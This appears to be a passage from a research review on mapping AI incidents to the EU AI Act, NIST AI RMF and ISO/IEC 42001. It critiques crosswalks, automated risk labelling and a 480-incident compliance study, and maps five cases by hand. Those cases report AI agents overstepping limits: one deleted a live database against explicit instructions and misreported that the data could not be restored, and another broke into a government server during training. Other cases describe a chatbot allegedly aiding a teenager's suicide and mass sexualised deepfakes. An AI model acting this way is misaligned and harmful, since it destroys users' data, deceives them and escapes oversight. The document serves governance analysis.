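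Dhiman gives the example of a bank's credit-scoring system. Annex III lists credit scoring, so the system is legally high-risk whatever the bank's tests show. The bank's own measurements might still show that little risk remains, and an ISO auditor might find its procedures in order. All three judgments can be correct, so Dhiman recommends recording each one and never letting a favourable measurement override the legal category. In an incident mapping, that means giving each framework its own column and leaving out totals such as "covered by two frameworks out of three", because the frameworks answer different questions.

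Dhiman proposes a single register of controls, each linked to its source in every framework. The proposal is conceptual, and nobody has yet tested it in a long-term field study. Its rows are also broad. The monitoring row, for example, groups Articles 72 and 73 of the Act with all of NIST's Manage function and two ISO clauses. Like a crosswalk, the register helps a coder find the relevant text but not transfer a rating from one framework to another.

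### Close and loose matches in the ISO crosswalk

NIST hosts the crosswalk between its framework and ISO/IEC 42001, but its *Crosswalk Documents* page names Microsoft as the provider. The page also warns that a listing does not mean either document fully covers the other.

Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024), in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, explain how much information such a table can record. They wrote the method for NIST's cybersecurity and privacy publications, but it suits other texts too. In their terms, a crosswalk records only that two items are related. A stricter mapping also records whether the first item is equal to the second, a subset of it, a superset of it, partly overlapping with it or unrelated to it. The mapper also states whether the comparison concerns the items' wording, their meaning or the results of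 putting them into practice.

Some rows of the NIST-hosted crosswalk pair closely matching entries, judging by their titles and wording. Measure 2.4, for example, calls for monitoring a system's behaviour in production. The crosswalk pairs it with ISO clause 9.1 on monitoring and measurement, and with guidance on operating a system and keeping event logs. A coder who finds evidence of such monitoring has good reason to examine the ISO entries too.

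Manage 2.4 matches its four ISO entries only loosely. It calls for mechanisms to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in ways its makers did not intend. The ISO entries cover intended use, information for users, technical documentation and processes for responsible design, and none of their titles mentions deactivation. If an incident shows that a company had no way to shut down a faulty system, the coder can rate Manage 2.4 "not met" but has learned almost nothing about whether the company met those four entries.

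The crosswalk also omits an obvious pair. In the hiring example, Manage 4.3 and the ISO control on communicating incidents address much the same problem. The matching ISO guidance, B.8.4, appears in three other rows of the crosswalk but not beside Manage 4.3. A researcher who relied on the table to choose ISO provisions would have missed this match.

Every NIST subcategory in this crosswalk has at least one ISO entry, so the table cannot show gaps. NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology*, which the US standards committee INCITS supplied, does show gaps. It compares the framework with a narrower standard on assessing the impact of AI systems, and leaves 8 of NIST's 19 categories blank, including all four under Manage. Many of those blanks reflect the standard's limited subject, but they let a researcher see where its coverage ends.

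### Assigning AI Act risk levels with a model

The largest incident collections contain more cases than people can code by hand, so researchers have begun to use language models. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) groups 264,776 news reports into 54,386 incidents and gives each a risk level based on the AI Act: unacceptable, high, limited or minimal.

The models were trained and tested on a set of 2,285 labelled incidents. A language model proposed the labels, two experts independently reviewed them, and a third person settled disagreements. The experts' agreement was substantial (kappa = 0.74), but this figure covers the annotation as a whole, with no separate result for risk level. Both experts also started from the same proposed labels, which may have raised their agreement.

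Zhang and colleagues then used 80% of the incidents for training and 20% for testing. They compared three models that received only instructions with two that they had also trained on the experts' labels.

| What the model had to decide | Accuracy across the five models |
|---|---|
| Whether the harm arose before or after deployment | 91.3–93.6% |
| Whether it was intentional | 71.0–79.1% |
| Whether an AI system or a human caused it | 64.5–82.2% |
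| The AI Act risk level | 49.6–54.0% |

Training on the experts' labels hardly helped the models classify risk level. It raised the smaller Qwen3 model's accuracy from 51.2% to 54.0% but lowered the larger one's from 53.0% to 51.4%. One likely reason is that risk level depends on the system's intended purpose, and the models had only a handful of news summaries for each incident. Newer models may do better, but they cannot reliably infer a purpose that the articles don't state.

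The trained version of the smaller model, which was 54% accurate, then labelled the full collection. Any share of "high-risk" incidents calculated from those labels could be badly wrong, and the accuracy figure does not show in which direction. If 300 of 1,000 incidents really involve high-risk systems, a model that is right 54% of the time for both those 300 and the other 700 correctly labels 162 of the 300 as high-risk. If it also labels 140 of the other 700 as high-risk, the published share is 30%, which is correct even though almost half the incidents counted as high-risk are mislabelled. If it instead labels 280 of the 700 as high-risk, the published share is 44%, with the same overall accuracy of 54%.

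Zhang and colleagues caution that their labels are not legal judgments and recommend them for aggregate analysis. But the errors cancel out only if the model wrongly adds about as many incidents to each level as it wrongly leaves out. Before quoting the share of incidents at any level, a researcher would need to know how often the model confuses each level with each other level. Hand-coding a few hundred randomly chosen incidents would give a rough estimate of these errors, which could then be used to correct the shares.

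The phrase "high-risk incident" is also misleading. A system's tier does not depend on how severe the harm was, so a rise in the share of such incidents would not show that incidents were becoming more harmful. The four levels in RiskNet do not cover the separate duties on general-purpose models.

### Machine-readable vocabularies

Coders can reduce some of this confusion by recording the facts that determine a legal category before choosing one. Golpayegani and colleagues built two vocabularies for this purpose. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) is a formal model of concepts and their relations that software can read and search. Its 56 classes include the system, its provider and deployer, the source of a risk, its consequences and the measures meant to control it. The Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) adds 402 more specific terms, including 118 purposes and 44 sources of risk.

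Golpayegani and colleagues' test for Annex III of the EU AI Act uses five facts: the domain, the system's purpose, its capability, who uses it and who is subject to it. Software can compare these facts with rules written from the Act. The team modelled two incidents from the AIAAIC Repository to show how the vocabularies work.

One incident concerned Uber's use of facial recognition to check that drivers were the registered account holders. If the system failed to recognise a driver twice in a row, the driver lost the contract. Several reported failures involved drivers from ethnic minorities. Golpayegani and colleagues consider the system potentially high-risk because it affected decisions about people's work. A coder who described the purpose only as "identity verification" could reach the opposite answer, because the biometrics entry in Annex III excludes systems whose sole purpose is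 to confirm that people are who they claim to be.

The other incident involved VioGén, a system that Spanish police use to estimate whether a victim of gender violence will be attacked again. It may fall under two entries in Annex III, law enforcement and access to essential public assistance. Officers could raise the system's score, but an outside audit found that they mostly accepted it despite warning signs. AIRO has separate fields for a risk and for the control meant to reduce it, so a coder can record that human oversight existed and look separately at whether it worked.

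Among 121 studies that cite the original papers on the two vocabularies, Golpayegani and colleagues found some by groups at IBM and Nokia Bell Labs that reused the vocabularies or the five-fact test. A community group at the web standards body W3C has also merged both vocabularies into its Data Privacy Vocabulary, which began with the GDPR, so a researcher can describe an incident once and query it under both laws.

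The vocabularies still depend on one team's reading of the Act, and they cover AI systems but not the duties on general-purpose models. VAIR also retains some purposes that legislators removed from Annex III before the Act became law, so a system whose purpose appears in VAIR is not necessarily high-risk. Golpayegani and colleagues demonstrated the vocabularies on one invented case and two incidents, which they chose partly because they were documented in detail. Most database entries contain far less detail than those for Uber and VioGén. The team also did not measure whether two people would describe the same incident in the same terms.

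## Five incidents mapped by hand

The EU AI Act, applied strictly, covers very little of what happened in the five incidents below. Three took place in the United States and one in Australia, and the Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. To test what its text could cover, the mapping treats the Act as if it had applied in full, in every country and on every date. It uses the 2024 wording because the Digital Omnibus took effect after the last incident.

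The NIST framework is voluntary, so every case has a force gap under it, and it is more useful to identify what the closest subcategory would have had the organisation do. For ISO/IEC 42001, the result depends on whether the organisation was certified. The five cases were picked by hand, so they can show where a provision's coverage ends but not how common each gap is.

### Robert Williams: a face match and an arrest

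On 9 January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at his home in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. They suspected him of stealing watches from a shop in October 2018. According to the complaint he filed in federal court in 2021, the Michigan State Police had run a still from the shop's security video through facial recognition software at Detroit's request. The software returned an old driver's licence photo of Williams. In their report to Detroit, the state police warned that the match was only an investigative lead, not probable cause for an arrest.

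A detective then put the photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who had only watched the video and had not witnessed the theft. She picked Williams. Prosecutors later dropped the case, and in June 2024 the city settled his lawsuit for $300,000.

The AI Act covers this system because Annex III lists remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement by comparing their biometric data with a database. The Article 5 restrictions on live facial recognition in public places don't apply, because the police searched with a recorded image after the event.

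The closest provision is Article 26(10), which bars law enforcement authorities from making a decision that harms a person's legal position based solely on the output of such a search. An arrest is that kind of decision. The city could argue that it did not rely solely on the software, because the contractor also identified Williams. That argument is weak, because she compared his photo with footage of the man the software had already matched him to, which added no independent evidence.

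Article 14(5) further weakens the reply. Providers must design these systems so that nobody acts on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. A contractor looking at a line-up does not meet this requirement. A country can exempt the police from the two-person rule by law if it considers the rule disproportionate, so a coder would need to check that country's law.

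This is a performance gap, although a second coder might disagree about the word "solely". The coding instructions should settle that point in advance.

The other two frameworks also have provisions that fit. Under NIST's Map 3.5, organisations should define, assess and document their processes for human oversight. Control A.9.4 of the ISO standard requires an organisation to use a system according to its intended uses and accompanying documentation, and the warning on the report described that limit. Both are force gaps, and ISO had not yet published its standard at the time.

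The result changes if the coder examines the software's supplier instead of the police. Williams is Black, and a December 2019 NIST study found that many face recognition algorithms produced more false matches for Black faces than for white ones. Articles 10 and 15 of the Act would require the supplier to examine its data for bias and to achieve suitable accuracy. The public accounts of the arrest do not show how the supplier tested this system, so the coder records an evidence gap for the supplier.

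Under the settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone on a facial recognition result alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. The line-up rule is more specific than Article 26(10) because it explicitly covers the step that went wrong.

### Raine v. OpenAI: a teenager and a general-purpose chatbot

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court that August. Their complaint alleges that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to confide in it. They allege that the chatbot gave him information about methods, discouraged him from turning to his family and offered to help with a suicide note. They allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, and that the company never ended the conversations or alerted anyone.

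OpenAI denies that it caused his death. In its answer to the court in November 2025, the company attributed the harm to misuse of the product. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had thought about suicide for years before using it. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI had published a statement accepting that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. That admission matters for the mapping because it doesn't depend on the parents' allegations.

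ChatGPT is an AI system and OpenAI is its provider, so the Act applies. Annex III lists high-risk uses. In education these include admissions and marking, but not help with homework. Annex III also covers emotion recognition, but the Act limits this to emotions inferred from biometric data such as faces and voices, which excludes a system that scores typed messages for signs of distress. ChatGPT was therefore not a high-risk system, and the duties on risk management and human oversight did not apply to it. Article 50 requires a chatbot's provider to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, but nobody suggests that Adam didn't know this.

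**Article 5 on vulnerable people.** The best argument that the Act does cover the case relies on Article 5(1)(b), which prohibits a system that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if it materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Adam's age satisfies the vulnerability element and his death the harm element. The provision covers systems that have this effect as well as those built for the purpose, and recital 29 confirms that nobody has to prove an intention to cause harm. That makes it a better fit than Article 5(1)(a), which for a case like this requires "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".

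Two elements remain in dispute. First, a regulator would have to show that the chatbot exploited his age, which seems to require more than failing to protect him. The parents' allegation that OpenAI designed the product to foster emotional dependence would help if they can prove it. Second, the regulator would have to show that the system changed his behaviour, and OpenAI's account of his earlier suicidal thoughts is meant to rebut that kind of claim. Recital 29 also excludes factors that are outside the provider's control and that the provider could not reasonably foresee. OpenAI would struggle to rely on this exclusion because it was already flagging messages about self-harm.

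Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, meaning risks on the scale of the EU as a whole. A single death would not qualify, but the wider problem might be large enough. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That estimate doesn't measure how many users the chatbot harmed. To count as systemic, a risk must also be specific to a model's most advanced capabilities. Even if Article 55 applied, it would leave OpenAI to choose the safeguards.

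This leaves a scope gap for the high-risk duties and arguably a performance gap under Article 5(1)(b). The NIST framework fits the facts more closely. Measure 2.6 calls for regular evaluation of safety risks, including whether the system can fail safely, and the Generative AI Profile lists "emotional entanglement" between people and AI systems as a risk. The nearest ISO control is A.6.2.6, on operating and monitoring a system. It would require OpenAI to define how it monitored ChatGPT in use, which could include what should happen after a message is flagged. OpenAI now holds a certificate, but a coder would have to check whether it held one during these months and whether that certificate covered ChatGPT.

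General law may do more than any of the three. The parents' claims include product liability, under which a company can be liable for a defective design or a missing warning. Courts have not always treated software as a product, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over another chatbot, Character.AI, to proceed as far as they concerned defects in the app itself. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and covers death and psychological injury. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

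Other families have brought similar suits. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) presents the San Francisco proceedings as a test of whether the law can hold the developer responsible. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe separate complaints that eight state attorneys general filed against the company in October 2026. These cases can lead to compensation or a change of conduct, but courts hear them only after someone has been harmed.

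### Grok: sexualised images of real people

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them in bikinis or without clothes. Grok's account posted many of the results publicly as replies to the original pictures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children.

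On 9 January 2026, X limited image generation on the platform to paying subscribers. Several days later, it announced that it had blocked Grok's account there from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and that the block applied to all users, including paying subscribers.

Grok's developer, xAI, is the provider under the AI Act. Annex III does not list image editors with no narrower purpose, so Article 50 is the closest match in the 2024 text. Article 50(2) would require xAI to mark the images as AI-generated in a machine-readable form. Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose that a deepfake is artificial, but private users do not count as deployers.

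Neither duty addresses the harm. Anyone who saw the replies could tell that Grok had made the pictures, since they came from its account, and the women were still humiliated. If xAI had marked every image correctly, it would have complied with Article 50 and the same pictures would have circulated. A coder who stops at "Article 50 covers deepfakes" would record a match and miss a scope gap. The provisions on manipulation in Article 5 do not cover this harm either, because the images did not harm the women by distorting their behaviour.

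The argument under Article 55 is more serious. Millions of images in under two weeks look like very large-scale harm, and the Act's definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable negative effects on fundamental rights. As in the Raine case, the obstacle is that the risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. Small, freely available tools could undress people in photographs years before Grok did. A lawyer for the victims could answer that the combination of a capable model with a social network's reach was unusual. But that describes how xAI and X deployed the model, and Article 55 mainly addresses the model itself.

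The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, fits that combination much better. Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms, including X, to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services. These platforms must also assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The European Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2026 to examine whether X had met these requirements for Grok.

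So European law as a whole did cover the incident, and the open question was whether X had complied. But those articles govern the platform, so they apply more easily to pictures that Grok posted on X than to pictures someone made in the separate Grok app and sent to a classmate. The EU has since added a prohibition to the AI Act that addresses such systems directly.

NIST's Generative AI Profile already included obscene, degrading and abusive content among its risk areas and specifically mentioned non-consensual intimate images. The closest subcategory in the main NIST framework is Map 5.1, which calls for estimates of each impact's likelihood and size, based in part on public reports of past incidents. Many such reports existed about "nudify" apps. ISO control A.5.4 would require xAI to assess the system's possible effects on individuals and groups, and a competent assessment would have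 considered people in photographs as well as users. Both are force gaps, unless xAI held an ISO certificate.

### Replit: a deleted production database

Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, spent part of July 2025 building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. He reported that on the ninth day the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. He had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent to make no changes. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

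Lemkin's posts and Masad's replies make up most of the public record. Both sides agree that the agent deleted the data, a level of agreement that mappers usually don't have. It is less clear why the agent did so. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that explaining such an event requires the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system, and information about the tools it could use. Public databases rarely contain this material because companies consider much of it sensitive. The agent wrote that it had "panicked", but this explanation is generated text and cannot replace the activity logs.

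Under the AI Act, Replit is the provider of a system that writes and runs code. The agent is not high-risk, because that purpose is not in Annex III and the agent is not a safety component of a regulated product. Articles 14 and 15 therefore do not apply, although both would fit the facts closely. Article 14 would require Replit to design the system so that a person could oversee it and stop it, and Article 15 would require the system to be resilient to errors. This is a clear scope gap, because a similar agent that deleted records while screening job applicants would be covered, even if the technical failure were identical.

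A coder could still try mapping the incident to the duties on general-purpose models, since Replit built its agent on other companies' language models. Article 53 requires a model's developer to give companies like Replit enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. That might have alerted Replit to the risk, but it would not have obliged Replit to keep the agent away from live data. The EU's code of practice for these models lists "loss of control" as a systemic risk, but the term refers to people losing the ability to direct or shut down a model on a large scale, and one deleted database falls far short of that.

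NIST's Manage 2.4, on mechanisms to disengage or deactivate a system, is the best match. The subcategory does not specify what counts as a mechanism, so it is unclear whether Lemkin's instruction, written in capital letters, qualifies. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter test, developed for insurance claims. Under this test, a written rule or a prompt does not create a boundary if the agent can still carry out the forbidden action with the tools and passwords it has. A permission setting that refuses the delete command would create one, as would a step at which a second person has to approve the command.

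By that test Replit had no effective control over deletion, so a coder can rate Manage 2.4 "not met". Without the test, another coder might count the freeze as a mechanism that failed and choose "partly met". The same distinction arises in a 2026 incident at a company called PocketOS. Leung and colleagues describe reports that a coding agent from Cursor deleted a production database and its backups there. The agent had reportedly been told not to touch production, but it found an access token with very broad permissions and used it.

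The nearest ISO control is A.6.2.4, on verifying and validating a system. It would require Replit to define tests and the criteria for passing them. One obvious test is whether the agent can write to a live database during a freeze, but the control doesn't specify that test, so a certified company could omit it and still satisfy an auditor.

General law is also of limited help. The revised Product Liability Directive covers the destruction of data only for individuals who did not use the data for professional purposes, and Lemkin's database was a business record. Computer misuse offences also fit poorly, because he had given the agent access himself. That leaves his contract with Replit, and software companies can usually limit their liability by contract.

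### The Medicare breach: an agent that nobody had released

Documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November 2026 describe this incident in detail, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges their account as a timeline. OpenAI had assigned an agent to research medical spending. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

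OpenAI later told the agency by email that the model had found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or personal information, or deleted anything.

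OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. The company sent its email on 10 September, to an address meant for tips from the public, and Services Australia's staff noticed it almost 36 hours later. In OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company accepts that its models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation, and apologises. The government's own report, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found both the timing and the method of the disclosure inadequate. (PM&C is the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.)

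Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the breach happened during the training of an internal-only model that lacked the safeguards of its public products. This is the decisive fact for the AI Act because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of AI systems and models before their release. If the exclusion applies, the Act would not have covered the agent even if the server had been in the EU.

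There are two arguments against applying the exclusion. The first is that Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", and this incident involved a government server on the open internet. But the Act defines that phrase as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, to gather data and check that it meets the Act's requirements. An agent that went beyond its task during training does not fit this definition well, even if its actions had real consequences.

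The other way is more promising. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission took the view that a general-purpose model's life begins with its first large training run, and that any later development by the same company belongs to the same model. If OpenAI was further training a model it already sold in Europe, its duties under Article 55 arguably continued through that training. The code of practice lists both cyber offence and loss of control among the systemic risks those duties cover. If the model was entirely new, the argument is much weaker. OpenAI has described the model only as internal, so outsiders cannot tell which case applies. On the facts disclosed so far, this is a scope gap, but it would become an evidence gap if the model turned out to share its origins with a released one.

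Australian computer misuse law seems to cover a break-in. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, written after similar incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in July, identifies two offences in the federal Criminal Code. Section 477.2 covers unauthorised modification of data, which could include the test file on the server. Section 478.1 covers unauthorised access to restricted data, meaning data behind an access control system. To apply section 478.1, prosecutors would have to explain how files that the agent reached without a password were restricted, perhaps by arguing that the server was never meant to accept such commands.

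The larger problem is proving intent. As Sparke Helmore points out, the prosecution must prove that a person intended the unauthorised access or modification, which is difficult if the model acted on its own. The Criminal Code allows a court to attribute intention to a company whose corporate culture tolerated or led to an offence. However, a company is normally responsible for the acts of its employees, officers and agents, and an AI agent is probably not an "agent" in that sense.

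Albanese announced that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). A few days later, The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported that the government would pursue charges if it could but had not yet determined who was legally responsible. The government has since accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, although EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no new reporting duty by themselves.

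NIST's framework makes no exception for unreleased models, which gives it an advantage over the Act here, but the incident shows force gaps under both Manage 2.4 and Manage 4.3. Manage 2.4 would again call for a way to stop a system that exceeds its intended use. OpenAI documented this breach almost two months after it happened, so any mechanism it had did not stop the agent in time. Manage 4.3 would call for telling those affected, which OpenAI did late and through a poor channel.

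The right ISO control is less obvious. A.8.5, which requires an organisation to determine and document its obligations to report information to interested parties, fits better than A.8.4, which covers only a system's users. Services Australia was not a user. This is an evidence gap because nobody outside OpenAI has seen such a document, though the company may have had one, and the public accounts do not show whether its certificate extends to models in training.

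### The five results side by side

| Incident | EU AI Act | NIST AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams arrest | Article 26(10): performance gap | Map 3.5: force gap | A.9.4: force gap |
| Raine v. OpenAI (allegations) | Scope gap for the high-risk duties; Article 5(1)(b) arguable | Measure 2.6: force gap | A.6.2.6: force gap, or evidence gap if OpenAI was already certified |
| Grok images | Article 50 applies but does not address the harm: scope gap | Map 5.1: force gap | A.5.4: force gap, unless xAI was certified |
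| Replit deletion | Article 14 would fit, but only for a high-risk system: scope gap | Manage 2.4: force gap | A.6.2.4: force gap, unless Replit was certified |
| Medicare breach | Article 2(8) excludes unreleased models: scope gap, unless the model shared its origins with a released one | Manage 2.4 and 4.3: force gap | A.8.5: evidence gap |

The Act works well for the Williams case because the police used the software for its intended purpose, which Annex III lists. Most of the Act's duties depend on a declared purpose or on the system's release, and in the four hard cases the provider had either declared no narrow purpose or not yet released the system. A chatbot can act as a teenager's confidant, and a coding agent can administer a live database, without anyone having declared that use. Adding such uses to Annex III would help only if legislators could predict them, and it would not cover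 an agent still in training.

Each hard case also has a provision that almost applies. Article 5(1)(b) may not apply because of the word "exploits", and Article 55 may not apply because it requires a risk to be specific to the most advanced models. For Replit, the missing element is a single entry in Annex III. The Act has text on vulnerable people, deepfakes, human oversight and systemic risk, so a study that matched incidents to provisions by subject alone would count all four cases as covered, even though none is clearly covered when every element is checked.

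General law fills some of the gaps, but how well it does so depends on who was harmed and how. Adam Raine's parents can sue over a defective product, while a business that loses its data has to rely mostly on its contract. The people in Grok's pictures had stronger protection where the pictures appeared on a very large platform. Services Australia was the victim of what looks like an ordinary hack, but prosecutors still need to identify a person who intended it.

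## A study of 480 incidents against the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and the GDPR

Mapping hundreds of incidents by hand is hard. In May 2026, Mumtaz and colleagues published a study that used software to rate 480 incidents against provisions of the AI Act, the NIST framework and the GDPR. They knew of no earlier work that had checked individual incidents against specific provisions of several frameworks.

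The study's main finding is that incidents an organisation detected itself were about 17 times as likely as those outsiders detected to show compliance with the EU AI Act's duty to monitor systems after release. Part of this difference comes from how the study measured compliance, and several of the other figures support weaker conclusions than the study draws from them.

### From 1,365 records to 480

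The incidents came from a copy of AIID that held 1,365 records. Mumtaz and colleagues kept only incidents from 2020 to 2026, partly because earlier ones often predate the vocabulary of monitoring, incident reporting and impact assessment that their software searched for. They then cut the sample in three stages.

| Stage | Records removed | Records left |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search and manual review for relevance to governance after deployment | 242 | 1,123 |
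| Exclusion of malicious misuse and pure misinformation | 555 | 568 |
| Two manual reviews to remove scams, impersonation, copyright disputes and other cases of limited relevance | 88 | 480 |

Excluding misuse and misinformation removed almost half of the remaining records. The results therefore describe about a third of the database and leave out most fraud and deepfake abuse. The exclusion would probably also have removed incidents like the Grok images, where users asked for the abusive pictures.

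Mumtaz and colleagues refer readers to AIID in their data statement but don't list the 480 records or the keywords, so nobody else can rebuild the sample exactly.

### How the software rated each incident

For each of nine provisions, the software searched the incident reports for certain kinds of words and sometimes also used AIID's structured data about the incidents. The NIST labels below are the study's own.

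| Provision | What the software looked for |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 72 (post-market monitoring) | How the incident was detected, plus words about monitoring |
| AI Act, Article 73 (serious incidents) | A severity flag, plus evidence of a report |
| NIST "Manage 1" (monitoring) | Evidence of monitoring |
| NIST "Manage 2" (response) | Words about remedies or corrections |
| NIST "Manage 3" (communication) | Words about disclosure or transparency |
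| NIST "Manage 4" (decommissioning) | Words about recall, suspension or shutdown |
| NIST "Govern 4" (accountability) | Words about responsibility or investigation |
| GDPR, Article 22 (automated decisions) | Words about human involvement or explanations |
| GDPR, Articles 33–34 (breach notification) | Words about notification or reporting |

For each provision the study treated as applicable, each incident then received one of four ratings: compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or insufficient evidence. Mumtaz and colleagues stress that these ratings describe what the incident reports contain and do not replace a legal assessment.

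A keyword search can return false matches and miss relevant reports. "Suspended" might refer to a faulty system, or to a driver whose account a faulty system had closed. A report may also describe monitoring in words that the search does not include. That risk is considerable because the field has barely begun to develop a common terminology, as NIST (2026) observed in a report on monitoring AI systems after deployment.

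The study does not measure how often the software was right. Mumtaz and colleagues leave a comparison with expert ratings to future research, although it is feasible. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently reviewed incident reports from AIID so that the team could compare eight language models with the experts.

Mumtaz and colleagues describe their method as comparable to Nach's earlier automated assessment of AIID incidents, published in the conference paper *Governance of artificial intelligence* (IEEE, 2025). By their account, Nach piloted the use of a language model to assess governance but did not match incidents to specific provisions of several frameworks. The methods may differ more than "comparable" suggests, since a language model can take account of context that a keyword search ignores. Mumtaz and colleagues report none of Nach's results,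 so the earlier work does not help confirm their numbers.

### The published results

Mumtaz and colleagues give some results only as percentages. The counts marked with an asterisk follow from those percentages.

| Finding | Share | Count |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence of post-market monitoring (Article 72) | 77.1% | 370 of 480* |
| No evidence of a serious incident report (Article 73) | 82.9% | Share of applicable incidents only |
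| A recall, suspension or withdrawal of the system | 57.5% | 276 of 480* |
| Compliance with the GDPR undetermined | 92.2% | 202 of 219* |
| Non-compliant under two or more frameworks | 9.8% | 47 of 480 |
| Detected by someone outside the organisation | 95.0% | 456 of 480 |

The abstract also reports that 99.6% of incidents had no documented data protection impact assessment, an analysis of privacy risks that Article 35 of the GDPR requires before high-risk processing. The study lists search terms for nine provisions, but Article 35 is not among them, so readers can't tell how the software looked for an assessment.

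The percentage also seems to use the wrong total. The study treats the GDPR as applicable to 219 incidents, but no whole number out of 219 gives 99.6% (218 gives 99.5%), whereas 478 out of 480 does. The figure therefore appears to count 261 incidents as lacking an assessment even though the study treats the GDPR as not applying to them.

### The 17-fold difference

Mumtaz and colleagues compared the 24 incidents that organisations detected through their own monitoring with the 456 that journalists, users, researchers, regulators or legal proceedings brought to light. They counted an incident as a success if it was compliant or partially compliant with Article 72. The percentages convert into the following counts:

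| Who detected the incident | Met or partly met Article 72 | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation | 21 (87.5%) | 3 | 24 |
| Someone outside it | 24 (5.3%) | 432 | 456 |
| All incidents | 45 (9.4%) | 435 | 480 |

Dividing 87.5% by 5.3% gives a ratio of about 16.5, which the study rounds to 17. Outsiders revealed more than half (24) of the 45 incidents with evidence of monitoring.

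The software used the detection method as an input when it rated compliance with Article 72, so an organisation that found the problem itself already had one piece of evidence in its favour. The study then compared the ratings by detection method, which makes the comparison partly circular.

Mumtaz and colleagues don't explain how the software combined the detection method with the keywords, and the published numbers are consistent with effects of very different sizes, so the size of this effect is unknown. The three internally detected incidents that failed do suggest that internal detection alone did not guarantee a pass.

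If words about monitoring were equally common in both groups of reports, and outside detection earned no credit, about 5% of each group would qualify on keywords alone. That is roughly one of the 24 internal cases, so the other 20 successes would exist only because the software counted the detection method. If instead all 21 successes had also qualified on keywords, removing the detection method would not change the result. Rerunning the comparison with keywords alone would show which possibility is closer to the truth.

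Even that test would not be fully independent, because when a company finds a fault through its own monitoring, a journalist explaining how it was found will probably mention monitoring.

The study reports p < 0.001 on Fisher's exact test, which means a gap this large would be very unlikely if detection method and compliance were unrelated. But the coding rule made them related from the start, so the test cannot show that internal monitoring has any effect.

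Mumtaz and colleagues point to a similar pattern under the NIST framework. By their measure, 23 of 24 internally detected incidents (95.8%) showed high or moderate alignment with it, compared with 265 of the 456 others (58.1%), a ratio of 1.65. The detection method is not a listed input for the NIST ratings, so this comparison is less circular, and the difference is far smaller.

The two comparisons are not independent, though. The study found monitoring under NIST "Manage 1" in 9.4% of incidents (45 of 480), the same number that met or partly met Article 72. Its table of missing safeguards also gives a single rate for both provisions. The software may therefore have used much the same evidence of monitoring for both.

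The remaining gap could have other causes. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that organisations with internal monitoring may be better run in general, and that AIID probably misses many incidents that companies find and fix quietly. Some of the 24 may also have become public because a company announced a recall. The announcement would show that the company had found the fault and withdrawn the product, which counts towards NIST alignment.

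The study uses the 24 incidents to project that compliance with the Act could rise from below 10% to above 85%, and to support its own compliance framework. It cautions that the projection does not establish cause and effect. With so few cases, reclassifying one incident would move the internal rate by about four percentage points.

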